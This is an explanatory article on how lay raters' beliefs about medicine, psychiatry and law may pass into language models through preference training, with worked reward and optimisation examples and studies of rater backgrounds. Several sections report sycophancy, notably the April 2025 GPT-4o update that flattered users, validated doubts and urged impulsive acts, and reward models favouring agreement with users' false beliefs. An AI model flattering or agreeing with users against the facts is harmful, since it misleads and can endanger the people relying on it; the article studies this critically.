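# How the lay beliefs of human raters shape language models' attitudes in medicine, psychiatry and law

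## How human judgements become part of a model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Besides training a model to predict text, companies pay people to write example answers and to judge which of several answers is better, and they train the model to produce more of what those people preferred. The people who judge are called raters. Many are lay raters, who have no professional training in the field the answer is about. For example, a person who has never studied medicine may decide which of two answers about antidepressants is better.

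Research evidence or settled law contradicts many of the public's beliefs about medicine, psychiatry and law. If raters share these misconceptions, models trained on their judgements could learn them. The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on lay raters' judgements and one on specialists', and compare their attitudes. No published study appears to have done this, so the case that raters' misconceptions reach models rests on evidence about the separate steps of training.

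### The stages of training, and where beliefs enter

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. No rater takes part, but the text contains popular misconceptions alongside the textbooks and court rulings that contradict them, and a pretrained model can reproduce both. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Developers use the later stages to select which of the things learned in pretraining the model should assert.

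The next stage uses demonstration data, example answers that the model learns to imitate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), one of the fullest public accounts, describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whose example answers covered roughly 13,000 prompts. A contractor who thinks that antibiotics cure colds may write that in an answer, and training then makes the model more likely to repeat it. Beliefs can also enter indirectly, through demonstrations written by other models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on ideal responses from humans "or existing models", and human raters had helped to train those models too.

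After the demonstrations, the InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The developers split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. Such comparisons are called preference data, and they let a rater pass on an error without writing it down or even believing it. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on this form of training, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and that all of them may be wrong. If both answers recommend antibiotics for a cold, the rater picks the better written one, and training rewards the error along with the writing.

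Developers also have to tell raters what "better" means. For the training data, OpenAI instructed its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and not to rank a more helpful answer above a more truthful one in high-stakes areas such as therapy and medical or legal advice. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave raters more freedom in an early project. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes its statement that it would "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what counts as helpful or harmful. Even under strict instructions to prefer the accurate answer, raters still have to judge which answer is accurate, which matters a good deal in medicine and law.

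Written criteria have even more influence when developers replace the human rater with a model judge, a language model that compares answers. The beliefs of whoever wrote the criteria then affect the comparisons, as do any beliefs the judge acquired from its own training. Specialists can also write such criteria, as scored lists called rubrics. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind current models comes from people and how much from model judges.

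Users are the last group whose beliefs can enter a model. They can rate a chatbot's answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes using the thumbs ratings, along with written principles, to shape how its models behave. In April 2025 the company added a training signal based on these ratings to an update of GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic (more inclined to please and agree), and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its early assessment, the company said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

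### Fact, value and style in one click

A rater's choice can express a misconception, meaning a factual belief that evidence can show to be false, such as that antibiotics cure colds. It can also express a value-laden attitude, for instance that people should keep their distance from those with schizophrenia. Evidence cannot refute such an attitude outright, but it can refute a factual belief the attitude often depends on, such as an exaggerated idea of how dangerous people with schizophrenia are. Or the choice may simply reflect a preference for longer answers or a warmer tone.

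Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, distinguish questions of fact from questions of value. Answering "What is the current immigration rate?" takes recall, while answering whether a country should stop immigration takes a normative judgement. They measure a model's position on a topic by sampling five answers to each of many questions, classifying each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed, and averaging the results. An attitude in this sense is a tendency across many answers, so one bad answer does not establish it.

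Suppose a user asks whether a neighbour with schizophrenia is a danger to the children next door. One answer, warm and neatly laid out, advises the family to keep away from him. The other explains in a dense paragraph that most people with the diagnosis are not violent. A rater chooses the first. She may believe that people with schizophrenia are usually violent, she may know that they are not and still want them kept away, or she may simply have found the first answer easier to read. Whatever her reason, the record contains only her judgement that the first answer is better than the second.

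Raters who hold no misconceptions can also prefer a false answer because of how they rank reasonable aims. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. The raters in their example all care about accuracy, referral to experts and calming the patient, but rank these aims differently. The rater who puts calm first prefers an answer assuring the user that he is certainly healthy, which nobody could know from the message.

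The same researchers tested how much of raters' behaviour 21 principles for chatbots could explain. They had GPT-4o judge which of two answers followed each principle better, then selected the pairs on which no principles conflicted. In Anthropic's data on harmlessness, the human raters still chose the answer GPT-4o had judged worse in 28.9% of these pairs. GPT-4o may have misjudged some of them, but many of the raters' choices could reflect reasons that nobody wrote down.

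Style is certainly one of the reasons. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three collections of human preferences using a score that is positive where raters favoured a trait and negative where they disfavoured it. Across the three, verbosity scored 0.16 to 0.34, structured formatting 0.09 to 0.23, and concision −0.09 to −0.29. Bhatia and colleagues examined answers on political and social topics, such as immigration and abortion, in two widely used preference datasets. The chosen and rejected answers differed mostly in features such as length and tone, and seldom in the position they took. If medical and legal pairs are similar, most of the raters' choices carry no information about a misconception, which makes the relatively few pairs that do differ on the facts more important.

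Researchers who want to know why raters made their choices have to infer the reasons afterwards. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) did so by prompting GPT-4o to make an informed guess about which features of style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness had led to each recorded choice.

### From clicks to a reward

Training needs a score for any answer the model might give, including answers that no rater has seen. Developers therefore train a second model on the preference data, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. The usual basis is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

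P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. The reward model assigns each answer a single number, its reward, written r_A or r_B. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where e is about 2.718, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give σ(0) = 50%. The formula also implies that the reward gap, r_A − r_B, equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves P unchanged, and no particular reward value means that an answer is true.

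A single number also does not show why raters preferred an answer. For example, a misconception might lower an answer's score by 0.5 points, because most raters know better, while its clear layout raises the score by 1.35. The answer would then score 0.85 points higher than the alternative, and about 70% of raters would choose it. Raters who believed the misconception and did not care about layout could produce the same gap. A reward model can separate the two influences only if the data include enough pairs in which layout and content vary independently.

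The last stage, preference optimisation, makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers do not let the model chase reward without limit, because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those it was trained on. They maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and it is zero if they have not moved. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, which requires r(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every answer y. Rearranging gives the optimal policy, "policy" being the technical name for the model's probabilities of giving each answer:

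π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π(y) is the probability that the optimised model gives answer y to a given prompt, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, usually the model after training on the demonstrations. r(y) is the reward, and exp(x) means e raised to the power x. The developers choose β, a positive number; a small β makes the penalty weak and the optimisation strong. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values must be divided by their total over all answers to give probabilities that add up to one.

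Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can aim at the same optimum without a separate reward model, by training directly on the pairs. The raters still influence the model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

### A worked example

A hypothetical prompt asks whether antibiotics will cure a cold and has two possible answers, "yes" and "no". If 70% of raters prefer "yes", the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If the model produced "yes" 10% of the time before optimisation, the odds of a "yes" were 1 to 9, and optimisation multiplies these odds by exp(0.85/β). At β = 1 the multiplier is about 2.3, and the share of "yes" answers rises to about 21%. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is 5.4 and the share is 38%. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is roughly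 4,800 and the share is more than 99%. The table adds two other starting points.

| Share of "yes" before optimisation | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 21% | 38% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

A model's final answers depend on both its earlier training and the raters' preferences. With a strong penalty, a model that rarely gave the false answer still rarely gives it, even though a clear majority of raters preferred it. With a weak penalty, the starting point hardly matters, and the 30% of raters who chose the correct answer have almost no effect. If only 30% of raters had preferred the false "yes", its share would have fallen from 10% to about 5% at β = 1 and to almost zero at β = 0.1. Whether strong optimisation is dangerous or useful therefore depends on which answer most raters prefer.

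Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse this two-answer case (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from raters). They show that a gap between raters and model remains even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Without the penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time. With the penalty, the model never gives an answer that the reference model never gives, whatever the raters think. Xiao, Li and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority's preference disappears, preference collapse.

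### How far real training departs from the example

The example assumes that the reward model fits the raters exactly, that only two answers exist, and that optimisation reaches its optimum, none of which is true in practice.

Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose judgements they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. These rates are better than they sound, since the contractors agreed with one another in only about 73% of cases. Even so, the reward for any single medical or legal claim may be a poor reflection of the raters' actual view.

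A real model can word a reply in countless ways. The formula still fixes the ratio of any two answers' probabilities, but the total share of false answers now depends on the rewards of all the answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this general case for prompts in which the user states a false belief. Under weak optimisation, agreement with the belief grows if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can increase agreement even when correcting answers earn more on average. If the model almost never agreed to begin with, weak optimisation changes little.

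Training also usually stops short of the optimum. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, at which the formula would turn a 70% majority into virtual certainty. But developers can stop training well before that point, and Xiao and colleagues interpret public remarks from OpenAI as a sign that the company does so. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models trained on human preferences ranked competing principles much as the raters did, while the language models trained with those reward models ranked them quite differently. The language models' rankings came from choices between two answers, which may not match what the models write when a user asks a question. Even so, a belief that reaches the reward model may change before it reaches the finished chatbot.

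Shapira and colleagues also measured whether rewards favour false beliefs in practice. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken view, and had publicly available reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected him. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the corrections did on the rest. The researchers offer two explanations for the bias towards error. Raters may like answers that support the user, whatever their own beliefs, or they may share the user's misconception and pick the answer that matches their own view. Reward scores alone don't show which explanation is right. If the second matters much, the bias should be strongest where the person who asks the question also judges the answers, as users who vote generally do, but this is a conjecture.

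## Three views of where a model's lay attitudes come from

Suppose a chatbot keeps telling users that people with schizophrenia are dangerous, or that signing a contract obliges them to pay a charge the company hid from them. Raters may have rewarded such answers, and the model's pretraining text and demonstrations may already have made them more likely. Some researchers would argue that one has to show the lay judgement is an error before looking for its source, and that on some questions it isn't.

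In the formula for the optimised model, raters shape the reward, r(y), and earlier training sets the starting probabilities, π_ref(y). Both terms can favour the same false answer, so the raters and earlier training can both be to blame, and some researchers give arguments for each.

### Raters reward what sounds right to them

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey what can go wrong when developers train models on human judgements. They list "common misconceptions" among the causes of low-quality labels from raters. They consider this problem tractable, meaning that better methods could reduce it without abandoning human feedback. They are less hopeful about difficult material, which people judge badly even with full information and plenty of time. In one study they cite, people checking a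 model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having no time limit. Those people could compare each summary with the original passage, whereas a rater without legal training usually has nothing to check a confident paragraph on tenancy law against.

Mistakes that raters share matter more than random ones, which tend to cancel out. If each rater independently judges a claim correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 101 raters will be right about 98% of the time. But if a misconception is so common that each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, and hiring more raters will lower that figure further. Casper and colleagues point out that raters' mistakes can be correlated, and that current methods treat disagreement between raters as noise, so the majority wins. If most raters share a misconception, the correct judgments of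 a nurse among them are therefore treated as noise.

Comparisons can also hide the value of specialist knowledge. Casper and colleagues give an example, adapted here to medicine. Answer A gives a plain tip that every rater values at 1 point. Answer B warns of a drug interaction. Raters value B at 10 points in the 40% of cases where they see the warning's importance, and at 0 in the rest. B is worth 4 points on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons.

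The reward model can also overgeneralise from the raters' preferences. If raters favoured "natural" remedies for colds and headaches, it might score such remedies highly for serious illnesses too. Developers may not notice, because they often test the trained language model by asking people whether they approve of its answers. Casper and colleagues observe that training and testing are then likely to fail in the same cases.

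Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, conclude that developers need methods that go beyond "unaided, non-expert human ratings". Their experiment with common misconceptions gave them reason to doubt that raters reliably prefer true answers, so collecting more ratings may not be enough to improve the reward model. Their wording allows for either helping the existing raters, for instance with another model's criticism of each answer, or finding raters who know the field.

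Sharma and colleagues concede that earlier training probably contributes to sycophancy, which was already present when reinforcement learning began. But they argue that reinforcement learning should have removed it if the reward model had strongly penalised it. The same reasoning applies to misconceptions. Raters may allow a false belief to survive by failing to reject it, even if they didn't introduce it. This is easier to defend than the claim that they introduced it, because it requires only that they can't tell the false answer from the true one.

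If raters are responsible in either way, changing the raters should change the attitude. Otherwise identical models trained on lay and on specialist judgements should differ most on claims where the two groups disagree, and hardly at all where they agree. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using survey answers from demographic groups rather than from lay people and specialists.

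### The model had the attitude already

Some people trace a model's lay attitudes to pretraining because later training seems to add little. *LIMA* (2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users, or roughly, how to answer.

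Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, collect three kinds of argument for the hypothesis. About 1,000 examples can turn a pretrained model into one that follows instructions well. Developers can adapt a model by training added parameters that amount to less than 1% of its size. Sometimes a carefully written prompt is enough, with no further training at all. To put these arguments on one scale, the researchers define the complexity of a task given a model:

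C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches performance δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

According to the hypothesis, this length is small for many tasks but would be very large without the pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any working program sets an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks.

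Raters' choices carry very little information by comparison. Choosing one of two answers conveys at most one bit, so 100,000 choices convey at most 12.5 kilobytes. That seems too little to give a model a whole set of popular beliefs about mental illness. The beliefs must have come from a richer source, and the obvious candidate is web text.

This argument works better for knowledge than for attitudes. A model trained on both textbooks and tabloids needs no new knowledge to switch from the attitudes in one to those in the other, and a single bit is enough to specify which of two known positions it should take. The hypothesis is disputed even as an account of knowledge and reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) calls it "at best, an over-simplification", because more training examples kept improving the models' reasoning and suitable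 later training helped them use new knowledge.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose how a model might choose between known positions. They suggest that the model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, from real people to fictional robots, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their formal statement, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, and it shifts weight towards characters who would have given that answer and away from the others. They are unsure how complete this account is, and they do not rule out that models learn new abilities in later training.

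If the account is right, raters could spread a misconception without ever judging an answer about it. For example, a model might at first be equally likely to answer as a doctor or as a wellness blogger. Raters then pick five breezy answers about travel and cooking, each of which the blogger would be twice as likely as the doctor to give. If each answer counts as independent evidence, the odds become 2⁵, or 32, to 1 in favour of the blogger, and the model also becomes more likely to express the blogger's opinions on vaccines. Real training is unlikely to be this simple, but the example shows how a change of raters could alter a model's medical attitudes for reasons unrelated to anyone's medical beliefs.

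Demonstrations may do more than preferences to select a model's attitudes. Bhatia and colleagues argue that demonstrations generally set a model's stances on value-laden questions, and that preference data seldom change them afterwards because the chosen and rejected answers take such similar positions. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, so it can reflect that model's leanings as well as what raters want, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

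If earlier training is the source, the model should show the attitude before any rater has compared two answers. Replacing only the pretrained model should also change the attitude more than replacing only the raters. A pretrained model can express almost any belief given the right preceding text, such as a hospital leaflet or an angry forum post, so the attitude counts as present only if the model favours the misconception when it answers an ordinary question as an assistant. If the attitude appears only after training on demonstrations, lay people may still be the source, because contractors without medical or legal training may have written the demonstrations.

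### Which lay judgements are mistakes

Both explanations assume that a specialist's answer is the standard and that departures from it are errors. This is often doubtful. Specialists can disagree on principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) attribute psychiatrists' conflicting ratings of chatbot answers to coherent but incompatible clinical frameworks. There are also questions that come up in a clinic or a courtroom that are not for clinicians or lawyers to settle.

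Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers have to decide what raters are for. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, and the designers can then overrule them. They may give evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, like a small legislature, because they represent the public, which gives a developer reason to follow their decision even if it disagrees. Coyne doubts that a lone rater has this authority, but argues that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be guided by them.

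The table follows Coyne and shows who should judge in each role and how a developer can check the judgements. The last column shows what this means for lay raters.

| Role of the raters | Who should judge | Suitable check | When a lay judgement is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to decide as the designers would | Comparison with the designers' own labels | When the designers would have decided otherwise |
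| Giving evidence about facts | People with expertise in the field | Agreement between raters | When the facts contradict it |
| Giving evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither of the above, since communities disagree | When it misreports what the community thinks |
| Holding authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Neither of the above | Only when it is not a reasonable answer to the question |

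Suppose a user with toothache asks whether it is safe to double the maximum dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen), and a rater prefers the answer that says it is fine for a day or two. As evidence about a fact, this judgement is mistaken, because high doses of the drug can cause serious liver damage. Coyne uses medication dosage as an example of a question on which raters should serve as evidence. A vote by a representative panel of the public would not make the dose safe, but the panel could reasonably decide whether chatbots should give doses at all or send people to a pharmacist. A doctor's disagreement alone would not show that decision to be wrong.

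The verdict may change if the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgement. If company policy is never to state a dose, a rater who prefers an answer that gives the correct dose has made a mistake by that standard. But if the designers want medically accurate answers, Coyne argues that they should choose raters who can judge accuracy, which in practice means hiring pharmacists or doctors.

The legal example concerns charges that a company imposes on a customer by deceit. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes a survey by Sommers and Furth-Matzkin of 56 lay people and 92 clerks in California courts. Compared with the clerks, the lay people thought that the customer had consented to a greater degree and that a court was more likely to enforce the charge. They may also have thought the charge fairer.

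A chatbot trained on such lay judgements might tell a cheated customer that nothing can be done. What a court would do is a question of fact, and a lay rater who overestimates enforcement gets it wrong. But legal training gives a person no special standing to say what is fair, and a developer who wants to know what the public considers fair should ask the public. A question about consent could be of either kind, because the word has a legal meaning and an everyday one, and the rater has to know which one is meant.

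Real instructions seldom make the raters' role clear. Coyne notes that OpenAI asked the InstructGPT contractors to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply company policy, their own understanding or community standards. Data collected this way probably mixes all three, and nobody can tell afterwards which lay choices were errors.

If this criticism is right, replacing lay raters with specialists should correct attitudes on settled facts, but elsewhere it should only replace one group's values with another's. Models trained on the views of different schools of psychiatry should also differ from one another. On this view, false answers about antibiotics or paracetamol are still errors, but researchers should not count every difference between the public and the professions as a misconception.

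### What would settle the disagreement

Much depends on whether lay raters can recognise errors in specialist answers. Raters who usually recognise the false answer, even if they believed it before the task, would tend to remove misconceptions from a model. Good intentions and clear instructions will not help raters who cannot recognise it. Their ability to do so may well vary by claim, since far more people know that antibiotics do not cure colds than know which drugs interact.

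Raters' errors also matter only to the extent that preference data can change a model's attitudes. Even badly misinformed raters will have little effect if the two answers they compare rarely differ on the disputed fact, or if the developer optimises only weakly for their preferences. But if a small number of clearly contrasting pairs is enough to reverse an attitude, a few mistaken choices could do serious damage.

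Specialists are worth their higher cost only if their judgements are more accurate on facts and consistent enough for a reward model to learn from. When specialists disagree on principle, a developer who hires them is also choosing, perhaps unknowingly, between schools of thought.

Finally, training still has to convey specialists' good judgements to the model. Giving specialists' choices more weight doesn't help when both answers in a comparison are wrong. A rubric can include the fact that matters as its own item, so that it is scored separately from layout and tone, but the rubric covers only what its writers thought to include.

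## Who the raters are and whether their backgrounds change the model

Developers published their fullest descriptions of raters between 2020 and 2022, when they relied mostly on freelancers and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online). The published figures cover age, country, education and similar traits, so they don't show whether a rater knew any medicine or law.

### The raters developers have described

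*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the public documentation of six model families from five companies. The table gives its figures for two groups of raters from 2022, the contractors who judged answers for InstructGPT and the crowdworkers who judged them for an early Anthropic assistant.

| | InstructGPT contractors | Anthropic crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 53% Southeast Asia, 17% United States | All in the United States |
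| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or younger |
| Gender | Almost even, with 5% non-binary or other | Almost even |
| Education | 90% with an undergraduate or master's education | Over 70% with an undergraduate or master's education |

Most of these people had been to university, but a degree in economics does not help much with a question about drug interactions. OpenAI selected applicants who were good at spotting sensitive content and whose labels agreed with its researchers', but did not select for specialist knowledge. If the researchers shared a popular misconception, selecting for agreement would favour applicants who shared it too. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the model towards their own preferences as well as the contractors', because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

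Anthropic was less selective. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a core group of about 30 workers, half from the freelance site Upwork and half from Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk. According to Chalkidis, the company chose the most prolific Mechanical Turk workers and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of quality. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the core group's weekly comparisons, and being paid by the task encouraged them to keep conversations short. Raters paid this way have little reason to check whether a claim about a medicine is true.

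A few people can therefore have a lot of influence. OpenAI hired 56 contractors, most with at least an undergraduate degree, to help train WebGPT, a model that searched the web before answering. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that five of them provided about half of the data, or roughly a tenth each on average. A mistaken belief held by one of those five would have affected far more comparisons than the same belief held by most of the other contractors. Figures for the whole group, such as the share with a degree, don't show this difference in influence.

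OpenAI also had only one contractor judge most InstructGPT comparisons to save money, so nobody could outvote a contractor who chose the wrong answer. The reward model could still learn from other people's choices on similar prompts, but the data may have contained no prompts similar to a question about an uncommon drug.

Other groups of raters were also unrepresentative. *LaMDA* (2022) reports that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among the crowdworkers for Google's chatbot LaMDA. The raters in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be White and American. Whether such imbalances matter for medical or legal answers depends on how much beliefs about those subjects vary with age or nationality.

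### What developers no longer disclose

Later documents contain much less information about raters. In OpenAI's reports from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (August 2025), Chalkidis found nothing further about how raters were selected. Anthropic states in its reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4 that outside platforms recruit and manage the people who choose between answers, but the statements Chalkidis quotes do not describe those people. Google mentions considering gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but it is unclear whether these include collecting preference data.

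Developers have also begun to pay doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and judge answers. An outsider cannot tell from the OpenAI and Anthropic documents in Chalkidis's survey how much of a model's preference data these specialists supplied, or whether a psychiatrist or a non-specialist contractor judged the answers about schizophrenia. This makes it hard to trace a current model's attitudes back to its raters. The InstructGPT contractors are a useful historical example, but today's raters may not resemble them.

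Anthropic published about 160,000 of its early comparisons, so outside researchers have been able to study them. OpenAI has released no preference data from the GPT series.

### Users as raters

Some reward models learned from the public's votes before they learned from paid raters. Anthropic first trained its early reward models on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using those communities' votes as a sign of quality. A popular answer on a health forum may be correct, but people need no qualification to vote for it or to press a thumbs-up button in a chatbot.

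OpenAI used feedback from users both to train its April 2025 update of GPT‑4o and to help decide whether to release it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings supplied one of the new training signals. The company then gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the model. The company's automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy.

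Some of OpenAI's own testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block future releases, even when tests with users look good.

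The released model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could endanger someone in a manic episode, for instance. Users' approval did not prevent this. This case is still poor evidence about lay and specialist raters, because the testers who noticed a problem were experienced designers of model behaviour, not clinicians.

### Training the same models on different people's ratings

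Comparing finished models is a weak way to find out how raters influence them. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the answers of people in US opinion surveys. Some of the models had only been pretrained, while the developers had adapted the others with demonstrations or human feedback. But the models also differed in size, data and training methods, so a difference in opinions could have several causes. Training copies of one model on different people's ratings is a better method.

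Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. The answers came from an open model without safety filtering. The researchers told it to give some answers as an empathetic person and others as a believer in patriarchy, so the participants saw a wide range of views.

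People who rated the same answer gave different scores in about 85% of cases. Some of the variation was associated with raters' gender, politics and race. With other characteristics held constant, men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants.

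The researchers then took seven open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and trained separate copies on the ratings of different groups. Within each contrast, both groups contributed the same number of ratings. The training method was direct preference optimisation, the method of Rafailov and colleagues that needs no separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers of the trained copies, with these results averaged across the seven models:

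| Raters compared | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no such training, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. The differences also appeared only in the quality that the raters had judged. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ in emotional awareness from those trained on men's.

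Conservative and Black participants had given the answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. One possible explanation is that generous raters give high marks to answers that show only a little emotional awareness, so training pushes the model less strongly towards answers that show more. The results for men fit this, since men were more tolerant of toxic answers and the models trained on their ratings were more toxic. If the same happens with facts, lay raters could do harm by marking a false answer as highly as the true one, even if they don't prefer it.

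Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini, which scored the answers, has an idea of emotional awareness closer to that of liberal and White raters. Two human experts checked 50 answers and reached 85% agreement with its scores, but we don't know whether conservative or Black participants would have agreed with the scores.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement among raters. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, about 53% more than training on the majority's rating, which reduced it by 0.158. Using one person's rating did almost as well as the majority's, with a reduction of 0.146. The larger number of training examples can't be the whole reason that keeping every rating worked better, because training on the average rating reduced toxicity by 0.229 and, like a majority vote, uses only one rating per answer. The minority's ratings seem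 to have contained useful information that a majority vote discards. Training only on answers on which all raters agreed produced the smallest reduction, 0.039, but this left few answers to train on.

These results support Casper and colleagues' complaint that current methods treat disagreement as noise. Keeping every rating gives a well-informed minority some influence, but it doesn't settle whether a specialist's rating should count for more.

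The training method made a larger difference than the choice of raters. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.159. With the same amount of data, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which has the model write several answers and rewards those that score above the group's average, reduced it by only 0.020. The researchers compared groups of raters only with direct preference optimisation. With the other method, the differences between groups might have been too small to detect, so the results are not an estimate of how much raters' backgrounds affect commercial models.

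In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 crowdworkers whether a moderator would have to treat two social media comments alike if they were nearly identical but referred to different groups, such as men and women. Their answers varied with age, politics and education. The odds of accepting different treatment were 21% lower among people who had only finished high school than among those with at least a bachelor's degree.

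The researchers combined these judgements with older data and trained small models to predict the labels of particular groups. Models trained on labels from groups divided by gender, race or age behaved differently, but they were not consistently best at predicting the labels of the group they were trained on. Models trained on younger people's labels predicted those of people aged 38 and over with a balanced accuracy of 62.9%, where 50% is chance, compared with 59.1% for models trained on the older group's own labels. Lerner and colleagues suggest that the amount of data and the level of disagreement within each group may partly explain this. The training labels were also the workers' guesses about what an average American would think, which may have obscured differences between their own views.

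Education is the characteristic in this study closest to specialist knowledge, but the researchers could not test its effect on the trained models because the older data did not include it. Ali and colleagues list gender, age, ethnicity, politics and country, but not profession, and they trained the models on ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness, not of truth. Differences between raters can evidently affect a model, but the size of these effects is little help in predicting whether raters' misconceptions also do. The effect of knowledge could be larger than the effects measured here if specialists agree on a fact that most lay raters get wrong, or close to zero if the answers being rated rarely differ on that fact.

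### Raters without a settled view

Both experiments treat a rating as a sign of what the rater thinks, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that this is always justified. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. A lay rater choosing between two paragraphs on tenancy law may be in the same position, and may have to pick one without holding any misconception about tenancy.

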